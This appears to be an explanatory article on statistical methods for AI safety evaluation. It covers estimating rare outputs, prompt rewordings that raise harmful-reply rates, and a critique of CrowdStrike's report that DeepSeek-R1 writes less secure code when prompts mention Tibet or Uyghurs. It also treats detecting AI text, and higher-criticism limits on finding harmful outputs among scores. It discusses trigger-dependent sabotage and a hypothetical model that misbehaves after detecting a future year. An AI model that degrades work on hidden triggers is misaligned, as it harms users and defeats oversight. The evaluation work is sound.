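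RARETRAP starts with 1,000 random prompts and ranks them by a measure of severity, such as the length of the reply. It keeps the top tenth and makes small random changes to those prompts, accepting only changes that keep the reply above the cut-off for that tenth. Once it has a new set of 1,000, it repeats the process until enough replies reach the target. Each round multiplies the estimate of the probability by 0.1.

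In one test, the target was a response of at least 6,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its medium reasoning setting. The cut-offs for the first three rounds were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and about 23% of the last set reached the target. The estimated probability was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 23 per 100,000. The estimate took 3,700 prompts. That many ordinary random prompts would have produced fewer than one such response on average, and an evaluator would have needed about 43,000 to expect ten.

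Eshra and colleagues studied very long replies and endless repetition in ten open models, and only very long replies in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each estimate took 200 to 3,700 prompts, depending on how rare the behaviour was. In four settings where direct sampling was also practical, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% interval of the direct estimate. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those checks covered.

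The method works well for length because a reply can get longer step by step. Many harms have no obvious gradual scale like this. If a chatbot either gives a dangerous instruction or refuses, there may be no intermediate replies to guide the search. RARETRAP can also miss a separate group of dangerous prompts. If one random prompt in 10,000 belongs to such a group, the first 1,000 prompts have about a 90% chance of containing none from it, and small changes to other prompts may never produce one.

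### Do the test prompts resemble real ones?

RARETRAP's probabilities also depend heavily on where its prompts come from. It builds each prompt by turning random numbers into 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a small model or of the model under test. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B exceeded 20,000 tokens 54.5% of the time with prompts built from its own vocabulary, but only 0.9% of the time with prompts built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore say their figures are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

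Even natural prompts that mean the same thing can carry very different risks. Angell and colleagues had Grok 3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Direct sampling supported the general pattern. Given 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, Phi-4 gave a harmful reply to 5 of the requests in their original wording and to 31 in their worst rewordings. An accurate estimate for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the risk when users ask for the same thing in other words.

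Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of harm for each of 7,725 rewordings, then used a random 30% of them as test prompts to predict the worst cases among the rest, which served as new prompts. If *F* is the share of test prompts with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − *F*ⁿ. The predictions were close to the actual results. But the random split probably put rewordings of the same request in both groups, which made the new prompts unusually similar to the test prompts. The formula also gives a risk of zero for any τ higher than the worst test prompt's harm probability, because *F* is then 1.

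Recent real conversations, like those in OpenAI's deployment simulation, would be more realistic, but Jones and colleagues warn that attackers may change their prompts in response to the model. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. An evaluator could correctly estimate the model's risk for every prompt people send today, but that estimate would no longer apply in 2032.

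## What does a raised rate prove when no single output does?

A behaviour can also be so common that a single instance proves very little. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. All coding models sometimes write insecure code, so the claim depends on whether R1 did so more often when those subjects were mentioned.

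### The DeepSeek-R1 experiment

For CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt told the model that it was a helpful coding assistant, and the researchers added details about the customer that were irrelevant to the tasks. In one version the code was "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". Other versions mentioned a bank, a well-known American company, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

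The researchers used 121 versions of the system prompt, including one with no added details. They sent each task five times with each version, for a total of 30,250 responses per model. A second model then scored the security of each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). The researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 from its published weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service couldn't affect the results.

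DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no trigger words. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) gives a figure of 16% for one Western open model. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2%. This is 8.2 percentage points above its baseline, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. CrowdStrike also says that mentioning Falun Gong, the Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code, but it gives no overall rates for those prompts.

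### Why one flawed program is weak evidence

CrowdStrike illustrates the effect with a program for handling PayPal payments. When the prompt mentioned a bank in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a program that had passwords or other secrets written directly into the code, read users' data unsafely and wasn't valid PHP, the language requested. Without that phrase, the model wrote a secure version.

Ordinary prompts produce flawed programs too. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) cites earlier studies that found flaws in about 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions of security-sensitive code in 2021, and in 9.8% to 42.1% of code from later models. If DeepSeek-R1's rate is 19% without the trigger and 27.2% with it, a single flawed program is only 1.4 times as likely with the trigger.

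Comparing the flawed version with a secure one doesn't help much either, because even a meaningless change to the prompt can introduce a flaw. Sternfeld and colleagues made tiny random changes to prompts for three coding models. In one case, a typo that changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" made an older DeepSeek model leave out a check that stops an archive from writing files outside its folder. Random sampling is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers set the temperature to zero, and when they ran each original prompt three times, the verdict varied in only 2 of 324 cases.

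Individual outputs are more informative when the base rate is close to zero. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete website in a prompt that contained several triggers, including the Uyghurs. The site had an admin page that anyone could open. CrowdStrike repeated this several times and found severe flaws every time, while websites for a football fan club had much milder ones. If the fan-club sites never left out access control, each site from the trigger prompt that did would be good evidence of an effect. But CrowdStrike doesn't give the number of attempts or a count of each flaw in the fan-club sites.

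### Does the headline figure hold up?

CrowdStrike says the deviations were statistically significant but doesn't name the test or give the baseline sample size. The calculations here are therefore an outside check.

Each version of the system prompt produced 250 programs (50 tasks times five attempts), so 27.2% is 68 flawed programs. If the baseline also came from 250 programs, the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 points, and the 8.2-point difference is 2.2 standard errors. That would be significant at the 5% level (*p* ≈ 0.03) for a single comparison planned in advance.

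But CrowdStrike could have compared 120 versions with the baseline. If none of them had an effect, we would still expect about two to exceed the baseline by this much. With a Bonferroni correction for 120 comparisons, the difference would have to be 3.5 standard errors to be significant. Even if the 19% baseline were known exactly, the Tibet result would fall just short, at 3.3 standard errors above it.

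The standard error of 3.8 points is unreliable because the five attempts at each task aren't independent. Some tasks probably lead to flawed code whatever the system prompt contains. CrowdStrike used the same 50 tasks for every version, so comparing each task with itself would remove that source of noise and could strengthen the result. It could also weaken the result, because the excess is only about 20 programs and a few tasks might account for most of it. Four tasks that went from no flawed programs to five out of five would account for nearly all of it. The evidence would then come from four tasks rather than 250 programs, and if the trigger had no effect, four tasks that changed would all get worse one time in 16.

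This doesn't refute CrowdStrike's broader claim, because related versions can be pooled. The published list of phrases suggests that the researchers combined Tibet with 12 contexts, including one with no other detail. That would give 3,000 programs from prompts that mention Tibet, and 3,000 from prompts with the same contexts but no place or group. Even after correction for the eight places and groups on the list, a rise from 19% to 22% would be significant if the programs were independent. CrowdStrike may have done something like this, but it published only the rate for one narrow combination. Uren therefore suspects cherry-picking and assumes that the other combinations were less bad. If CrowdStrike chose the example because its rate was high, 27.2% probably overstates the true rate for that prompt.

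Someone could settle the narrow question by choosing that one prompt in advance and generating new programs. About 410 programs with the phrase and 410 without it would give an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 19% to 27.2%.

### Which baseline, and which programs?

Even a phrase that has nothing to do with politics can change the code a model writes when it is added to a prompt. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave two other models irrelevant descriptions of the user, covering nationality, gender and experience. They found no systematic pattern in security flaws across more than 35,000 programs. But Gemini 2.5 Pro solved slightly fewer problems on average when the prompt included a description, while GPT-OSS-120B solved more with every one of the 18 descriptions than with none. It would therefore be fairer to compare a prompt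 about Tibet with prompts that mention politically harmless places than with one that mentions no place.

*China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, a Tom's Hardware article based on a Washington Post report from September 2025, gives an earlier account of CrowdStrike's tests. It puts the typical flaw rate for industrial control systems at 22.8%. If that figure came from the same experiment, mentioning an industrial control system would account for almost half of the 8.2-point rise, and mentioning Tibet would account for only 4.4 points, or 1.1 standard errors.

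The same article reports a much larger effect, a flaw rate of 42.1% when the control system was for the Islamic State. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 61% of requests on behalf of the Islamic State and 45% of those for Falun Gong. If CrowdStrike left refusals out of the flaw rate, the 42.1% may come from only about 98 programs. The difference from the 22.8% baseline would then be about 3.5 standard errors, right at the corrected limit. The model may also have refused some kinds of task more often than others, which would leave a different mix of tasks from the baseline.

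### The check on the judge

To check the judging model, one person scored 85 randomly chosen responses. The model's labels for which responses were vulnerable matched this person's 91% of the time, so they differed on about eight. The model's F1 score, which combines missed flaws and false alarms, was 0.89.

If the F1 score refers to vulnerable code, the two figures imply that at least 31 of the 85 responses (36%) were vulnerable, well above both 19% and 27.2%. The sample may have included responses from weaker models, or the check may have used a looser definition of "vulnerable" than the headline did. In either case, the judge's error rates on DeepSeek-R1's code could differ from those in the check.

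A judge that was stricter with code for Tibet could also create a difference where there was none. The check couldn't reveal this, because 85 responses spread over 121 versions is less than one per version.

### Has anyone repeated it?

One public attempt to reproduce the result failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes work by gersonkroiz and a colleague in a research training programme. They compared two of CrowdStrike's triggers with a control on 20 tasks, with five attempts at each, and noticed no difference. They also tried asking the judge simpler yes-or-no questions. They then ran 282 prompts from a public security test that detects flaws with a fixed program instead of a language model, and again noticed no difference.

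This attempt is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's result. With 100 programs per condition, it had only about a 28% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%. The larger test would have had about a 64% chance at the same rates. The attempt also started from a much higher baseline, since its judge rated about 85% of the control programs vulnerable, and a commenter who read the programs agreed that they were insecure. That left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. The two teams may have used tasks of different difficulty or different standards for what counts as a flaw. gersonkroiz points out that CrowdStrike left out many details needed to replicate its experiment.

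Anyone who tries to replicate the result should also record which copy of the model they use. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to several models, and DeepSeek-R1's answers differed significantly from those of the other, mostly Western models. The copy of DeepSeek-R1 hosted by Amazon showed no such difference. These were written answers rather than code, but a result replicated on one copy may not apply to another.

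DeepSeek had not answered the Washington Post's request for comment when the first figures came out, and no public reply seems to have followed.

### How many of the flaws did the trigger cause?

Suppose CrowdStrike's rates are exactly right and nothing but the trigger differs between the two conditions. Of every 100 programs with the trigger, 27.2 are flawed, and 19 would be expected without it. The attributable fraction is the excess divided by the observed count:

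(27.2 − 19) / 27.2 ≈ 30%

The excess is a net figure, so it doesn't show that there is a 30% chance the trigger caused the flaw in any given flawed program. The trigger might cause flaws in some programs and prevent them in others, for example by making the model more careful about a system that sounds important. The table shows three possibilities per 100 programs, all of which give the same two rates.

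| Flaws prevented by the trigger | Flawed either way | Flaws caused by the trigger | Share of the 27.2 that the trigger caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 8.2 | 30% |
| 5 | 14 | 13.2 | 49% |
| 19 | 0 | 27.2 | 100% |

The attributable fraction is therefore the lowest share of flawed programs that the trigger could have caused. It is the actual share only if the trigger never prevents a flaw. CrowdStrike's experiment can't test that assumption, because nobody can see what the same attempt would have produced without the trigger.

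Even if the assumption holds, 30% is an average. If four tasks fail only with the trigger, and the other tasks fail equally often with or without it, the trigger caused every flaw in the four tasks and none in the others. To apply the 30% to a particular program, we would also have to assume that nothing about the program, including its task, makes the trigger a more or less likely cause of its flaw.

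The calculation counts flawed programs, so it also misses changes in the kind of flaw. Suppose a program would have had a weak password check without the trigger, but has an exposed database with the trigger. It counts as flawed either way, even though the trigger caused the exposed database.

The attributable fraction is also uncertain. With 250 independent programs in each condition, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 50%. Using 22.8% as the baseline lowers the best estimate from 30% to 16%.

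### A raised rate doesn't show intent

The title of FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a policy brief from a Washington research institute, goes further than CrowdStrike did. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to explain the pattern, and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A model trained to comply might learn to associate Falun Gong or the Uyghurs with something bad, and do worse work when they come up.

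FDD argues that the flaws come from inherent bias rather than poor training data, because they appeared only after the model had finished its written reasoning. CrowdStrike's report describes that pattern for refusals, where DeepSeek-R1 would sometimes write a detailed plan for a Falun Gong project and then decline to help. Such a refusal is better evidence of a learned political rule than a flawed program is, since CrowdStrike found that Western models almost always wrote the code. But the refusal doesn't show that anybody wanted the model to write flawed code for the customers it did help.

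Tom's Hardware lists other explanations from the Washington Post. DeepSeek might be sabotaging its government's opponents, or taking extra care over code for American customers because it wants their business. The model might have seen less high-quality code from Tibet than from the United States. It might have learned by itself to treat some groups as rebels. All of these would raise the flaw rate for Tibet relative to the United States, so the raised rate can't show which is right. The Islamic State result complicates the political explanation, since many governments outside China also treat that group as an enemy. A model that wrote worse code for any group it had learned to associate with wrongdoing could produce the same flaw rates.

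The distinction soon disappeared in politics. Uren quotes Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, as saying the research showed the Chinese Communist Party would use "any tool at its disposal" against American security. Uren thinks this claim is not entirely justified on technical grounds. A company choosing a coding assistant has less need to know whether anyone intended the code to be insecure, because it is equally dangerous either way.

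### Estimating AI-written text without classifying any of it

Researchers who study AI-written text often can't tell whether a particular sentence came from a model, but they can estimate how many sentences in a large collection did. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to peer reviews, the reports that researchers write on each other's papers.

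Suppose a word such as "meticulous" appears in 0.1% of sentences written by people and 1% of those written by a model. In a collection of 100,000 sentences, we would expect it in 100 if people wrote them all and in 1,000 if a model did. If it appears in 190, that is a tenth of the way from 100 to 1,000, so the model wrote about 10% of the collection. This calculation is the Rogan–Gladen correction, with the word used as a very inaccurate test. About 100 of the 190 sentences containing the word came from the model and 90 from people, so the word is almost useless for identifying who wrote any one of them. The model's other 9,900 sentences don't contain it.

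Liang and colleagues combined many such words. They treated each sentence as a draw from the mixture

(1 − α)*P* + α*Q*

where *P* is the distribution of human sentences, *Q* is the distribution of AI sentences, and α is the share that came from AI. They estimated *P* from reviews written before ChatGPT existed, and *Q* from reviews that they had a model write from the same instructions. To calculate *P*(*x*) for a sentence *x*, they multiplied together the probabilities that a human sentence would contain each adjective in *x* and lack every other adjective on their list. They calculated *Q*(*x*) in the same way from the AI reviews. They then chose the α that makes the whole collection most probable, which is the one that maximizes

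Σ ln[(1 − α)*P*(*x*) + α*Q*(*x*)]

In tests on mixtures of human and AI reviews with a known AI share of 0% to 25%, the method's estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the truth. The best alternative tested, which classified sentences one at a time and counted the results, was off by up to 11.2 points. Liang (2026) reports in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* that three existing detectors gave almost the same estimate whatever the true share was. Detectors can also be unfair to individuals. Seven popular ones wrongly labelled more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated.

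*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to complaints, press releases and job advertisements. The table gives results from both studies. ICLR, NeurIPS and CoRL are conferences on machine learning and robotics.

| Collection | Estimated AI share before ChatGPT | Estimated AI share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
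| ICLR reviews | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS reviews | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL reviews | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Complaints to a US financial regulator | 1.5% | 17.7% |
| Press releases on Newswire | 2–3% | 23.8% |
| Job advertisements from small firms | 0–2% | 5–10% |

The highest estimate for reviews was 16.9%, at EMNLP, a language processing conference for which the researchers had no earlier reviews. They found no significant increase in reviews for *Nature* journals. The estimate for United Nations press releases rose from 3.1% in early 2023 to 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024. Growth slowed in most collections after 2023, perhaps because everyone who wanted to use AI already did, or because newer models write more like people.

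An estimate that AI wrote 10.6% of sentences could mean that about a tenth of reviewers used AI for everything or that all of them used it for about a tenth of their sentences. The 2024 study found that the method counts text as AI-written when a model expands a reviewer's own notes into full sentences, but that correcting grammar has little effect on the estimate. It also found a higher AI share among reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, so the method can show which groups use AI more without identifying any person who does.

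### When people already write like a model

The small shares estimated for text from before ChatGPT are false positives, and the false positive rate can be much higher in some groups. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (Wu and Yao, 2026) applied the method to abstracts of papers published in 2021, when practically none of the text could have come from ChatGPT. With one set of word frequencies for all subjects and countries, the average estimate was 4.4%. But it was below 1% in mathematics and 17% in economics and management, where people already used more of the words common in model output. Subtracting the overall average from the figure for economics and management would leave a false excess of nearly 13 percentage points.

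Wu and Yao then estimated the word frequencies separately for each combination of country and subject. The average hardly changed, but the standard deviation between groups fell from 5.2 to 1.6 points. For papers from 2025, the single set of frequencies gave higher estimates of AI use than the separate sets did for the United States and Britain, and lower estimates for Russia, Brazil and Japan. Wu and Yao don't claim that their separate estimates are free of bias.

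A trial on summaries of Japanese research grants had even larger errors. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) found an average estimated AI share of 14.9% in human-written texts and 88.8% in model-written texts. If the estimates rise in a straight line between those two points, a reading of 20% would mean a true share of about 7%. In the same trial, a trained classifier was better at telling the two kinds of text apart, so the advantage that Liang and colleagues found over classifiers doesn't hold everywhere.

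The mixture formula also gives the probability that a single sentence came from AI: α*Q*(*x*) / [(1 − α)*P*(*x*) + α*Q*(*x*)]. Like the share of a judge's flags that are right, this probability depends on the base rate. In the one-word example, a sentence containing the word has a 53% chance of being AI-written when α is 10%, but a 9% chance when α is 1%.

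## When can the harmful outputs not be picked out?

In CrowdStrike's experiment, nothing in a flawed program showed whether the trigger words had caused the flaw. Evaluators often have slightly more evidence about each output, such as a judging model's suspicion score, which tends to be higher for harmful outputs. But if the scores of harmful and harmless outputs overlap, a pool can provide strong evidence that some outputs are harmful without showing which ones.

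Statisticians study this problem with the rare-and-weak model, in which each of *N* outputs has a score. The scores of harmless outputs follow the standard normal curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A fraction ε of the outputs is harmful, and their scores follow the same curve shifted up by τ. The harm is rare when ε is small, and weak when τ is so small that the two curves overlap heavily.

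### A million scored outputs

Suppose an evaluator scores 1,000,000 outputs, with ε = 0.001 and τ = 2. The pool contains 1,000 harmful outputs with an average score of 2, but nearly 23,000 harmless outputs score above 2.

She counts the scores above 3. If every output were harmless, she would expect about 1,350, with a standard deviation of 37. With the harmful outputs in the pool, she finds about 1,507, which is 4.3 standard deviations above the expected count. Chance would produce an excess this large in about one harmless pool in 100,000, so she has detected the harm.

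Only about 159 of those 1,507 outputs are harmful. If she reported them all, nearly nine in ten of her reports would be wrong, and she would still miss 841 harmful outputs.

She could use a stricter cut-off. A score of *x* is e^(2*x* − 2) times as common among harmful outputs as among harmless ones. At a score of 3, that ratio is 55, but harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so an output that scores exactly 3 has only a 5% chance of being harmful. An output is more likely harmful than not only above

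*x* = τ/2 + ln((1 − ε)/ε)/τ

which here is 4.45. About 11 outputs score that high, and 7 of them are harmful. She misses the other 993.

No other cut-off would give her fewer mistakes. With this one, she wrongly flags 4 harmless outputs and misses 993 harmful ones, making 997 mistakes, compared with 1,000 if she flagged nothing. The scores are therefore almost useless for telling which outputs are harmful, even though they leave little doubt that some are.

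*Detection Boundary and Higher Criticism Approach for Rare and Weak Genetic Effects* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2014) describes the same limit in genetics. When signals are too weak for how rare they are, no procedure can make substantially fewer classification errors than there are signals. The researchers therefore test whether a whole set of genetic variants affects a trait, and leave identifying the individual variants to later experiments.

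A bigger pool makes it easier to detect that harmful outputs are present but hardly helps to pick them out. In a pool of 100 million outputs, the excess of outputs scoring above 3 would be 43 standard deviations, but only about one in ten of the outputs above 3 would be harmful. The cut-off of 4.45 would still miss 99.3% of the harmful outputs. About 25 outputs would score above 5.5, and 23 of those would be harmful, so the evaluator would gain a few clear cases out of the 100,000 harmful outputs in the pool.

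### Tukey's 250 tests

The evaluator chose a threshold of 3 in advance. The best threshold depends on ε and τ, which she wouldn't normally know. The table shows what she would find at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Expected count if all are harmless | Expected count with 1,000 harmful | Excess in standard deviations | Share above threshold that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158,655 | 159,338 | 1.9 | 0.5% |
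| 2 | 22,750 | 23,227 | 3.2 | 2% |
| 3 | 1,350 | 1,507 | 4.3 | 11% |
| 4 | 32 | 54 | 4.0 | 42% |

The excess is largest at a threshold of about 3.35, where it reaches 4.4 standard deviations. Lower thresholds let in too many harmless outputs, and higher ones leave too few harmful outputs to count.

A method called higher criticism searches all the thresholds. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, trace it to a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 significance tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior researcher points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing the whole collection by comparing the two numbers:

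(11 − 12.5) / √(250 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ −0.44

He suggested that a value of 2 or more would show the collection as a whole was significant. The psychologist's value is below zero, so the 11 results are not evidence of anything.

The evaluator's count above 3 is the same statistic at a significance level of 0.135% instead of 5%. Donoho and Jin calculate it at every level up to some maximum and keep the largest value. Each output gets a p-value, which is the chance that a harmless output would score at least as high. Sorted from smallest to largest, these are *p*₍₁₎, *p*₍₂₎ and so on. If all the outputs were harmless, a share of about *p*₍ᵢ₎ would have p-values as small as the *i*th one, while the share that actually does is *i*/*N*. The higher criticism statistic is

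HC = max over *i* of √*N* (*i*/*N* − *p*₍ᵢ₎) / √(*p*₍ᵢ₎(1 − *p*₍ᵢ₎))

Because the search tries many thresholds, it needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm than a single test does. With one threshold fixed in advance, an excess of 1.64 standard deviations gives a 5% false-alarm rate. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, found by simulation that the full search needs about 4.75 in pools of 125,000. A single unusually extreme score can produce a huge value, so they also tried leaving out p-values below 1/*N*, which lowered the required value to 3.30. Both figures barely change with the size of the pool. The excess of 4.4 in the example is well above 3.30 but below 4.75, so an evaluator would do better to leave out the most extreme scores.

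### Detectable but not identifiable

Donoho and Jin also worked out how strong the harm has to be for detection to succeed. For very large pools, they set ε = *N*^(−β) and τ = √(2*r* ln *N*). The exponent β measures how rare harmful outputs are. It ranges from 1/2, when √*N* outputs are harmful, to 1, when only one is. The strength *r* is 1 when the average harmful score is about as high as the highest harmless one.

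On a graph of *r* against β, called a phase diagram, the detection boundary is the curve

*r* = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4

*r* = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

Above this curve, a good test's false-alarm and miss rates both approach zero as the pool grows. Below it, the two rates add up to nearly 1 for every test, so no test does better than ignoring the data. Higher criticism works everywhere above the curve and does not require knowing β or *r*.

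The identification boundary is the line *r* = β, which is always higher than the detection boundary. Klaus and Strimmer (2011), in *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features*, note that it can also be written as τ = √(2 ln(1/ε)). This formula doesn't contain *N*, which is why a bigger pool didn't help the evaluator find most of the harm. At that value of τ, the cut-off above which an output is more likely harmful than not is almost exactly τ, so about half of the harmful outputs exceed it. Picking out almost all of them requires *r* above (1 + √(1 − β))².

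The table converts the three formulas into values of τ for a pool of a million.

| Harmful outputs | τ needed to detect them | τ needed to pick out half | τ needed to pick out almost all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | close to 0 | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 7.4 |

Between the detection boundary and the identification boundary, an evaluator can know that the pool contains harmful outputs but be unable to find most of them. The example, with 1,000 harmful outputs and τ = 2, lies in this region.

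The formulas describe pools that grow without limit and can mislead for real ones. With 1,000 harmful outputs in a million, β is 1/2, and the formula implies that any τ above zero is enough for detection. But at τ = 1, the largest excess at any threshold would be only about one standard deviation. Donoho and Jin calculated that with β = 1/2 and *r* = 0.05, even ten billion scores give an expected excess smaller than the maximum that chance typically produces.

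The identification boundary isn't sharp in a real pool either. If τ were 3 in the example, the best cut-off would correctly flag about 211 of the 1,000 harmful outputs and wrongly flag 72 harmless ones.

The threshold where the excess is largest can be a poor cut-off for localisation, because most of the outputs it flags may be harmless. Klaus and Strimmer studied a version of higher criticism designed to use this threshold as a cut-off. In the example, it would put the cut-off at 3.07 instead of 4.45, so the evaluator would flag about 1,200 outputs, of which 88% would be harmless. As ε falls to zero with τ still at 2, the cut-off settles near 3.35, so she would flag about 400 outputs in a pool with no harmful ones. When τ is 4, which is above the identification boundary, the two cut-offs are 3.64 and 3.73, close enough that either would work.

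### Do real suspicion scores fit the model?

Real suspicion scores rarely follow a normal curve. For example, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) used a safety model's estimate of the probability that a conversation was safe. Higher criticism can handle such scores because it uses only p-values, which an evaluator can calculate from the scores of harmless outputs. Donoho and Jin found the same detection boundary for several other kinds of data, including one based on the search for hidden radio signals. According to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021), higher criticism is also optimal in many other settings, but it is unclear whether that holds when each case has several scores.

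The distribution of the scores matters more for localisation. Suppose harmful scores still average 2 but have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, because some harmful outputs are blatant and others subtle. With the best cut-off, now about 4.0, the evaluator would find 155 harmful outputs and wrongly flag 28 harmless ones. She would still miss most of the harmful outputs, but she would find over 20 times as many as before.

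The model also assumes that every output is equally likely to be harmful, but Angell and colleagues found that the risk varies greatly between prompts. Knowing which prompts are risky can make up for a weak score. Suppose all 1,000 harmful outputs were among 10,000 replies to prompts the evaluator knew were risky. Within that group, ε would be 0.1 and the cut-off would fall to 2.1. With the same scores, she would flag about 460 harmful outputs and 160 harmless ones.

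Similar outputs from the same user weaken the evidence here too. If they doubled the variance of the count, the excess above 3 would fall from 4.3 standard deviations to 3.0. Donoho and Jin warn in their review that higher criticism can perform poorly when strong correlations are ignored, though a modified version can use a known pattern of correlation to become more sensitive. Wu and colleagues showed that the method works for correlated genetic variants if each is strongly correlated with only a few others.

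### How well does she know the harmless scores?

The biggest difficulty is probably uncertainty about the distribution of harmless scores. The evaluator expected 1,350 scores above 3 because she assumed that harmless scores had a mean of exactly 0 and a standard deviation of exactly 1. If their standard deviation were 1.011, a pool with no harmful outputs would have about 1,507 scores above 3. A mean of 0.034 would have the same effect. A small change in the prompts or the judging model could easily cause a shift of that size.

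A gene study in Donoho and Jin's review shows how much the choice of null distribution can matter. They compared 3,571 genes in two types of leukaemia and got a higher criticism statistic of 6.1. If the scores were normal, chance would produce a value that high about 5 times in 100,000. When they estimated this probability by shuffling the data instead, it was about 1 in 100. Either result would count as significant on its own, but the second might not survive a correction for testing many behaviours.

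*Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) studies tests for when the null distribution (here, the distribution of harmless outputs' scores) is unknown. One approach assumes only that this distribution is symmetric, which may not hold for a safety model's scores. Symmetry means that a harmless output is as likely to score 3 above the centre as 3 below.

The evaluator could instead count high scores in a second pool of a million outputs from a version she trusts. Random error in the second count would reduce her excess from 4.3 standard deviations to about 3.0. She could also subtract the trusted version's score on the same prompt from each output's score, but the noise in the two scores would add up. *The Impossibility Region for Detecting Sparse Mixtures using the Higher Criticism* (Donoho and Kipnis, 2021) gives a formula in which a comparison like this halves *r*.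 In the example, τ would fall from 2 to 1.4, and the largest excess at any threshold would be only about 1.7 standard deviations. Subtraction would work better if differences between prompts caused much of the variation in scores.

Watermarked text avoids this problem. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's writing. In the scheme studied in *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (Blanchet, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a secret key gives every possible next token a random-looking number between 0 and 1, and the model is more likely to choose tokens with high numbers. Anyone with the key can look up the numbers for a finished text. Where an editor has replaced a token, the new token's number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the text is about, so the null distribution is known exactly.

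Even so, localisation is harder than detection. Blanchet and colleagues consider a text of *n* tokens in which the watermark survives at a share *n*^(−*p*) of positions. An exponent *q* measures how predictable the text is, since a model has little freedom to favour one token over another when the next word is obvious. Another exponent, α, measures how quickly the supply of rare tokens grows with the length of the text. Detecting that some watermark survives requires

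*p* + *q* < 1 and 2*p* + *q* − α < 1

Finding some of the surviving positions with very few false ones requires

*p* + *q* < 1 and *p* < α

With *p* = 0.3, *q* = 0.2 and α = 0.1, for example, detection is possible, but no method that classifies each token using only its own number can reliably find even a few positions. Such methods can't classify every position correctly for any values of the exponents. A method that analyses neighbouring tokens together may do better if the surviving watermark lies in long unedited passages.

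### Improving the score

A better judge increases τ. If τ rose from 2 to 4 in the example, the evaluator would find about 608 of the 1,000 harmful outputs and wrongly flag only 97 harmless ones. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, how well a scoring model detected harm at a fixed false-alarm rate depended strongly on whether it had been trained for that task. But the trained and untrained models scored different datasets, so the data may account for some of the difference.

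She could also combine several judges. Donoho and Kipnis show that combining *k* independent scores for each case multiplies *r* by *k*, and therefore τ by √*k*. Four independent judges, each as weak as the first, would together give τ = 4.

Judges that read the same text are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If the correlation between their scores were 0.5 for both harmless and harmful outputs, four judges would raise τ only to 2.5, and the evaluator would find about 71 harmful outputs. Even an unlimited number of such judges would raise τ only to 2.8, below the 3.7 needed to pick out half of the harmful outputs.

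### A limit of the data or of the method?

The 997 mistakes in the example are due to the limits of the data, because the evaluator knows ε and τ exactly and uses the scores in the best possible way. This holds as long as the outputs are independent and she has no information besides the scores. In other cases, an evaluator who fails to find harm might succeed by using a better method on the same data.

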